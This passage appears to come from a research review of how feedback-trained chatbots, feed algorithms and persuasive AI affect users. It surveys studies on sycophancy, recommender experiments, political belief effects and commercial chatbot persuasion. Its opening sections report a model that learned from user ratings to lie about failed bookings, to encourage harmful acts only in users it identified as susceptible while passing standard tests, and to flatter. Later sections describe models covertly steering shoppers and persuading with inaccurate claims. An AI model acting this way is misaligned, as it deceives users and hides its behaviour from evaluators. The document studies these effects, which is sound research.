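Chatbot makers can collect a more direct signal than clicks, for free, by letting users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot would learn from these ratings. They started with a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, which had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all their tests. A copy of the same model played the users and rated the replies, except in one setting, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did the rating.

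Within a few rounds of training, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings:

- As a therapist, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- As a booking assistant, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it agreed with extreme opinions.

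These simulated users all rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, at least for therapy. So the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

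Filtering the training conversations with another language model helped in some settings but backfired with the booking assistant. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Most of these conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps did not clearly make the behaviour worse, but Williams and colleagues found such training unstable and suspect that better methods would make it worse. Unlike item B, flattery is rewarded immediately, so even a system that optimises only for immediate reward can learn it. But the experiment had no real users, and its relevance depends on whether some people do reward bad advice, which is more plausible for 2% of users than for all of them.

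ChatGPT has since gone wrong in a similar way. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered it, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. People in small trials had seemed to like the new version, though some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

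The episode supports the claim that feedback training can produce sycophancy that nobody wanted. OpenAI also corrected the problem successfully. The flattery was obvious, users complained in public, and the company still had the earlier version to restore.

### What users approve of

Subtler flattery is harder to catch. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for it in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The researchers looked for conversations that might disempower people, by which they mean leading them to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They distinguished conversations that only had this potential from those that contained signs that disempowerment had happened, such as an expression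 of regret.

Claude models did the classifying to protect privacy. On a test set, more than 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
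| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user | about 1 in 300 |

At 100 million conversations a day, the first of these rates would mean about 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Claude rarely invented falsehoods. More often, it emphatically agreed with a user's suggestion, and the user built on the answer. The overall rates may be underestimates, because people who act on bad advice do not always come back to tell the chatbot.

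The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. But approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that were not their own. In many of those conversations, users expressed regret.

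This contrast may matter more for collective self-correction than the low rates do. Users can mark down only the mistakes they notice, so training on raw ratings would tend to remove the harms people recognise and reinforce the ones they don't. The evidence for this is indirect, because people choose whether to leave a rating and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

Instead of training on raw ratings, companies can use a preference model, which is software that scores possible replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. They then generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. This barely changed how often the replies were disempowering.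 So although users appeared to favour such replies, the preference model did not select strongly for or against them.

The share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from changes in the models, in the users or in who chose to leave ratings.

### A campaign to send people to bed

The most direct field evidence of a feedback loop comes from a Chinese short-video service with more than 400 million daily users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment the service ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the ranking software added a small bonus to these videos' scores between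 1 and 5 a.m., until the user had received one.

The researchers compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the first group. Livestreams, which were outside the part of the service the campaign altered, showed no effect.

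The increase outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, then the difference became too small to detect. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. That is a long time for a single reminder to affect use, but the effect was clearly fading.

One reading is that the system counteracted an attempt to correct it. The service tried to reduce late-night viewing, but the software learned from how people responded to the videos, and the feed became more engaging than before. Luo and colleagues call this an "algorithmic nudge reversal".

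They explain it as a better match to what users already liked. On their account, the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities, so it showed them few celebrity videos and never collected the data that would have corrected its estimate. The reminders supplied that data. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, this is learning rather than steering, because in Luo and colleagues' formal model users' tastes stay fixed and only the recommender's estimate of them changes.

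Both readings can be true. Someone may like celebrity videos more than what the feed used to show them and still regret staying up to watch them. The researchers measured viewing, not wellbeing, so the experiment does not show whether the users were better off.

The evidence for a better match is mixed. After the campaign, the feed gave more space to the kinds of video that often appeared alongside celebrity content, as the explanation predicts. But celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% over the next eight weeks, while the share for games rose by 3.9%. The researchers also expected the feed to change most for people who had seen a moderate number of celebrity videos before the campaign. The estimates are in the expected direction, but the differences are too small to rule out chance.

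Luo and colleagues doubt that habit explains the result, because the mix of videos changed and people did not just return to their old viewing. But their figures for the mix are daily totals. If feeds usually contain more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at noon, people who had merely got used to staying up would show a similar change. The experiment would then be more like item B, in which a habit began by accident and the software reinforced it.

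The share of recommendations for news also fell over the eight weeks after the campaign, by 1.3% for current affairs and 0.9% for civic news. People still received slightly more videos of each kind, because the feed was now serving more videos in total. Other experiments have directly tested whether changes in a feed affect political beliefs.

The researchers suggest that services could run similar campaigns to discover tastes their software has missed. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the original aim of helping people sleep. A manager who read these results and then followed the suggestion could hardly call the extra late-night viewing unintended.

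## What do experiments show about the effect of feed algorithms on beliefs?

The largest early tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the American presidential election of November 2020. Academics working with Meta changed the feeds of users who had agreed to take part, then surveyed them about politics. In one experiment, from 24 September to 23 December, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranked feed.

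People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language. Guess and colleagues detected no change in political attitudes, knowledge or offline behaviour. The *Reason* magazine article *our news feeds ourselves* (2023) quotes their conclusion that the findings "rule out even modest effects".

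Related experiments removed reshared posts or political ads, or cut content from like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that when like-minded content was cut, people also saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. None of the changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

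### A comparison that changed midway

During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that carried less misinformation than usual.

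Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused all of that fall and were in force throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have hosted more untrustworthy content than the one people saw. With the chronological feed's share set at 100, the share would be 59 in the ranked feed people saw and about 78 in the ordinary one. The ordinary feed's share would still be lower than the chronological feed's, but by about 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the dates don't match exactly.

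Facebook had announced the emergency measures publicly, but Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers had not discussed them widely, Courthouse News reported. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

The criticism weakens the claims about what people saw more than the finding that attitudes did not change, but it leaves open whether Facebook's ordinary feed would have affected attitudes. The episode is also evidence about whether these systems can be corrected. Facebook could apparently reduce the reach of untrustworthy news within weeks when it wanted to. Bagchi and colleagues cite some employees who said the company later dropped the measures because it wanted to grow.

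### Half an hour of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own imitation of YouTube, which avoided the problem of a changing algorithm. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a real video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos in all. Some people got balanced recommendations, with two videos that agreed with the one they had just seen and two that opposed it, while others got slanted recommendations, with three that agreed and one that opposed.

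The menus changed what people watched. Liberals with the slanted menu chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher than liberals without it, while among conservatives the slanted menu lowered that share by 12 points. Opinions hardly changed, and most differences were indistinguishable from zero. The largest exception was a shift of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates in one experiment who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose every video and, for some viewers, made the sequence more extreme as it went on. They found no substantial effect on attitudes across all four experiments.

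The experiments could detect persuasion even though participants watched videos about guns for only 23 minutes on average. The choice of a liberal or conservative first video shifted moderates' views, and its estimated effects were two or three times the smallest effect of the menus that the researchers could reliably have detected.

But the difference between the menus, one video in four, may have been too small to have an effect. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small, vulnerable group. They also can't determine the effects of the recommendations YouTube made before it changed its system in 2019.

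### Switching X's algorithm on

Most people in the Meta studies had used ranked feeds for years. If a feed had already changed their opinions, removing it might not reverse the change. Starting with some people who aren't using a ranked feed helps show what effect it has.

X made that possible by letting users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. The polling company YouGov recruited active users in the United States. At the start, 76% were on the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% were on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and offered them $2.50 to stay on it and take a second survey about seven weeks later. In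 all, 4,965 people completed the second survey.

Of these, 1,206 had begun on the chronological feed. The researchers switched some of them to the algorithmic feed, and that group ended up with more conservative views on policy and current events than those who stayed on the chronological one. On an index of all these questions, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile.

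The other 3,759 participants had started with the algorithmic feed. Switching it off moved their index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or affective polarization.

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues, such as immigration and crime (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
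| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

To compare the two feeds, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was almost the same, at 32% and 33%. Political activists' share rose from about 22% in the chronological feed to 27% in the algorithmic one. News organisations' share changed the most, falling from 27% to 11%.

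Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had such different effects. The algorithm might show a user posts by an unfamiliar activist, and the user might like them and follow the activist. If the user later returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear, because that feed shows posts from everyone the user follows. In the experiment, people exposed to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

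This is path dependence on a small scale. Unfollowing someone takes a few seconds, but people tend not to do it if they enjoy the posts. The explanation also fits experiments in which people left a service and so stopped seeing posts from every account they followed. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization, and leaving it before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that second result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

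But only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed shared their account names, and the difference in how many followed a conservative account was about ten people. That is weak evidence for explaining a change in a whole group's opinions.

### Persistence by inference

No one in the experiment went from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, Nature Asia, nonetheless describes the effects as "shown to persist" after users return to a chronological feed. The researchers inferred this from people who had used the algorithm before the experiment began and whose views did not change when it was switched off.

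The table fits that inference well. The three groups with recent experience of the algorithm gave similar answers, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. But only the switching was random, and people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often white and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that personality could still explain part of it. Someone who bothers to turn an algorithm off may react to it differently from someone who never thinks about it.

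Since the algorithmic feed was the default, many of the 1,206 users had probably used it before. If its effects never faded, those users should already have been influenced, and a second exposure should have had less effect than it did. The algorithm may have changed after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, or the effects may fade too slowly to detect in seven weeks.

The results also come from one service in one summer. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. X has since replaced its ranking software, and MediaPost (2026) reported in July that the company had fixed a fault that may have been filling feeds with posts from accounts users did not follow.

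Even a lasting move to the right would not show that a society had become worse at correcting its mistakes, because the participants could have been moving towards a mistake or away from one. The fall in news posts is more relevant to that concern, because a society depends on reporters to notice much of what happens. But exposure to the algorithm did not affect how many news outlets people followed, and nobody tested whether participants became slower to learn of events or to abandon a false belief.

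### Moving hostile posts

Switching an entire algorithm changes many things in a feed at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only participants' exposure to hostile political posts. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted a participant's X feed as it loaded and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including support for partisan violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 under a different title.

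The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans, recruited in July and August 2024. The extension left their feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. The 95% confidence interval for the first result is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

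About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad. These emotional differences had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended. The researchers did not survey participants again, so it is not known how long the change in warmth lasted.

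The effect might also be smaller outside an election campaign. The researchers accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from the most heated phase of an election.

The experiment shows that what a feed puts first can affect how people feel about their opponents. The evidence is mixed on whether the pursuit of engagement leads a feed to put hostile posts first. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel. People felt better about their own political side and worse about the other after posts chosen by the engagement-based ranking than after posts from a chronological feed. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement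 than other political posts, although political posts drew more than non-political ones.

Removing or adding hostile posts also did not measurably change how much people used X. If that held on a larger scale, a company could make its feed less hostile without losing users to a rival, so competition would do little to prevent the change.

### What 2026 has added

No one appears to have directly repeated the experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off yet. The nearest follow-up is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), a much larger test of alternative feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X either kept their normal feeds or received one of five alternatives, again through a browser extension. For example, one alternative moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down, and another added stories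 from reliable news outlets, which made up as much as 15% of the feed.

On average, the alternative feeds reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in how warmly people felt toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change equals two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes a very small effect sound impressive, but it doesn't mean that their feeds would return the country to the politics of two and a half years earlier.

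Participants with the alternative feeds knew no more about the news than the others, even when the researchers added news stories to their feeds. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise on X suggests that a company's existing feed may not be the most profitable, even after years of testing.

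*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) examined X's feed but did not measure beliefs. It reports that "For you" still showed more political, toxic and right-leaning content than "Following". The algorithm increased toxic content by 80% for left-leaning users, with no significant increase for right-leaning users.

*Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of why X's feed contains many posts that clash with users' own values. The researchers suggest that the reason may be that people argue with posts they dislike. This would fit X's 2023 ranking formula, in which a reply counted for far more than a like. An algorithm that treats an angry reply as a sign of interest would show the user more posts like the one that provoked it. That is a poor way to please people, but it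 also exposes them to disagreement, and a society needs some disagreement to correct its mistakes.

### From seven weeks to twenty years

Bocconi University's account of the X experiment, Costa's *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, asks what a few years might do if seven weeks can shift opinions. The answer depends on how quickly the effect fades. Suppose each week on the algorithm pushes a user's views by the same amount, and each week a fixed fraction f of the accumulated shift wears off. Then:

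shift after n weeks = ceiling × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

The ceiling is the point at which each week's push only replaces what has worn off. The measured shift of 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks is compatible with very different ceilings:

- If half the shift wears off each week, the ceiling is 0.12, and users have already reached it.
- If a tenth wears off, the ceiling is 0.23.
- If a fiftieth wears off, the ceiling is 0.91, which would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 82nd percentile.

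In this model, a user who had reached the ceiling and then left the algorithm would lose 0.12 in the first seven weeks, no matter how quickly the shift fades. Gauthier and colleagues found no such loss, so the model must be wrong about something. Their explanation is that people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to, so its influence continues after they leave it. Alternatively, the shift may fade so slowly that these users were still far from the ceiling, or they may never have been as easy to influence as the people who had chosen the chronological feed.

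The only evidence from a longer period suggests that effects level off. Stray and colleagues altered feeds for up to six months and measured a change of 1.5 degrees, while Piccardi and colleagues measured 2.11 degrees after one week. If the weekly effect had accumulated, 26 weeks would have produced about 55 degrees. The two teams changed feeds in different ways, so the comparison is loose, but it is strong evidence against assuming that short-term effects keep adding up at the same rate. In the Chinese experiment with sleep reminders, the extra viewing was also shrinking by the second month.

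Few people in 2043 will still have an opinion on the 2023 investigations into Trump, so a shift in opinion on a topic like that can't become entrenched for generations. A lasting effect would have to come from something that survives changes of topic, such as a habit of distrusting news organisations. None of these experiments lasted long enough for researchers to observe such a habit forming. A twenty-year experiment would have its own problems, because the company would probably replace the feed several times before it ended.

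### Effects on everyone at once

These experiments would also miss any effect that reaches the treatment and control groups equally, however long they ran. Suppose a ranked feed moves each of its users by 0.1 points on some scale of hostility, and also moves the whole country by 1 point because newspapers and politicians learn to write in the style that does well there. Researchers then switch 2,500 users to a chronological feed and compare them with 2,500 who keep the ranked one. The 1-point shift still affects both groups, so the researchers find a difference of 0.1. This correctly measures the effect of switching an individual's feed, but the ranked feed's full effect is 1.1 points on a user and 1 point on someone who has never opened the app.

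Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research on individual beliefs overlooks how ranking changes what people post. People learn which messages ranking spreads and post accordingly, which gradually changes the information available to everybody. The troll farms on Facebook that posted whatever drew engagement may be an example. Milli and colleagues similarly point out that the Meta election study could not capture changes in what people choose to post.

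Nobody knows how large the common effect is. Stray and colleagues could not estimate it from their experiment, but they expect that if a company adopted one of their feeds for everyone, polarization would fall by more than they measured, partly because journalists and politicians would adjust to the new incentives. That is plausible, but the common effect could also work against the individual effect. For example, if a feed made a few politicians so shrill that the public grew tired of them, its common effect might be calming.

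*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) attempts to study the system as a whole. It suggests that a chronological feed would make political debate less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarization when they compared individuals. The two results are compatible, because a debate can divide into separate camps without anyone in them coming to dislike the other side more. However, the new result is an estimate of what would have happened under a chronological feed, rather than the outcome of a trial.

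To measure a shared effect directly, researchers would have to change the feed for whole groups of people who read and write for one another. A university campus might be large enough to study gossip, but it would be far too small to study national politics, because a senator would not write differently to please one campus. Comparing countries would capture more of the effect, if some countries had no ranked feeds. As ranked feeds spread, it becomes harder to find a population that has not been living with them, and therefore harder for any society to learn how they have changed it.

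## How persuasive is commercial conversational AI?

A chatbot writes its own text and can answer an objection a second after the user raises it, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that other people wrote. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much a seller could gain from these abilities. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one to receive after the study.

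### Choosing a book

The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles at an average price of $7.40. The researchers picked a random fifth of them to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average as good as the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books up the results. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, made by OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5), Google (Gemini 3 Pro) and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

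In one version of the chat, sponsored books came first in a row of recommendations, but the model described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to take a sponsored book. In one of these three, they also warned participants and put a "Sponsored" label on the books, and in another they told the model to hide what it was doing.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
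|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, model persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, model persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone picking blindly would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. Placement alone did little. The share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book on the search page was statistically indistinguishable from 20%, and the share in the chat with neutral descriptions was not reliably higher than on the search page. When the model was instructed to persuade, about 34 more shoppers in every 100 chose a sponsored book than with placement alone in the same chat. The five models did not differ reliably.

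The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Most noticed none, and only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive model reported any steering, though those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and the warning, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that a label tells people about the book without making them see the model's advice as a sales pitch. That would also help explain why the detection score was only 35% even with the answer on the screen.

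The models praised the sponsored books lavishly, but their treatment of the other books seems to have mattered more. They added caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two, while descriptions of sponsored books ran 67 words longer. Conversations with more of this faint praise were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. The researchers did not vary the tactics themselves, so this is only a correlation. If the faint praise caused those choices, a chatbot could steer people without saying anything false, and fact-checking would not catch it.

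After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction. That interpretation is generous, because more than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, and people who care so little about a choice may be easy to steer. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, which means roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

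Participants also lost little by being steered, because the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade. Nobody tested whether the models could sell a bad book or a bad mortgage as easily. Each person shopped only once, and over many visits people might come to trust the assistant more, or get better at noticing when it steers them.

### Where would the instruction come from?

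The large effect followed an instruction the researchers wrote. Without one, their text analysis found little difference between the language the models used to describe sponsored and unsponsored books. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a chatbot starts selling as soon as someone pays for placement.

A retailer could still end up with a persuasive assistant without anyone asking for one. Suppose a retailer earns $1 for each sponsored book it sells and tries several sets of instructions for its assistant. One employee asks for neutral descriptions, and another asks the assistant to sound excited about featured titles. At the rates in the experiment, the neutral version would earn $268 from 1,000 shoppers. If the excited version worked as well as outright persuasion, it would earn $612, and the retailer would probably keep it.

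A customer survey might not reveal the steering either. In the experiment, people in all the chat groups, including those the model had steered, rated the experience above the search page. The retailer could discover the steering by reading the transcripts, but its sales and satisfaction figures would give it no reason to read them. Training a model directly on purchases could also teach it to steer customers, much as training on simulated users' ratings taught a small version of Llama to talk users out of a trip it had failed to book.

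Companies might also sell influence over the answer openly. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes a way to do this. The software amplifies activity inside a language model that is associated with a particular brand, and stronger amplification makes the brand more prominent in the replies. Advertisers choose from a menu of strengths and prices. The design also accounts for the user's benefit, so promotion that makes the answer worse costs more or does not happen. Anyone who built this would intend to steer the replies, but nobody would have to choose the combined effect on what users believe about thousands of products.

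### Persuasion about politics

Researchers have studied AI persuasion far more in politics than in shopping. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical version of the experiment, opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than in a control group.

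Talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Filling the conversation with facts worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

About 81% of those claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In one test, the researchers trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change a person's mind, then had it pick the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. With open models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. When the researchers combined the most persuasive features, about 30% of claims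 were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it stated more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy looks like a by-product of making more claims, which makes it good evidence of unintended harm. The selection software was set up only to change minds, and accuracy fell although nobody had asked for that.

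A comparison between two versions of GPT-4o is more troubling, because OpenAI trained both for general use. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed, so the cause is unknown. The researchers had also told the models to persuade in these conversations, so the accuracy of ordinary answers may not have fallen nearly as much.

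### Against champions and canvassers

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. A 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel in *Scientific Reports* pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference. Newer models have been more persuasive than people in longer conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about British policy.

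AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, had three weeks' notice and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

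The researchers then let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This raised their score to 9.7 points, though the improvement may be due to chance. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12.

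Participants were very poor at telling which claims were true. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims they had heard, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This may matter more for collective self-correction than the 13 points do. If truth has little advantage within a conversation, the advantage has to come from elsewhere, such as the people who train the models, someone who checks the claims afterwards, or a customer's own blood test.

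AI also raised more money than human canvassers did. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

### How much remains

In September 2026, the researchers followed up with the participants. Among the 2,782 who rated their political opinions again, typically after ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

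The 2025 experiments found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60% each month, 12.9 points would fall to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. The effect measured at ten months was 1.9 points, so most of the change probably fades quickly and a small part fades slowly. But the two sets of experiments used different models and issues, and the true figure after ten months could be as low as 0.4 points.

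A seller does not need the persuasive effect to last, because a purchase takes a minute. A belief would need either constant repetition or an effect that fades slowly to outlive the company promoting it. A chatbot that someone consults every day could provide the repetition, but no experiment has followed people through months of daily persuasion, and the evidence on feeds gives little reason to assume that repeated effects simply add up.

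### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can help a society correct itself. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and it had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker checked a sample of the model's claims and rated nearly all of them true.

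This effect lasted better than most of the political persuasion, perhaps because the model was answering the person's own reasons, or because the facts supported its case. The second explanation is weaker than it seems because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, other researchers have found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

So much depends on who chooses what the model argues for. Costello and colleagues designed their conversations to reduce false beliefs, but a company has no obvious incentive to do the same. Someone who believes in a harmful herbal supplement will not look for a chatbot to talk them out of it, while its manufacturer might pay a lot for one that talks others into it. The believer may still ask a general-purpose chatbot about the supplement for some other reason, and an honest answer would then do some good even though no one paid for it.

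### The modest record of ordinary advertising

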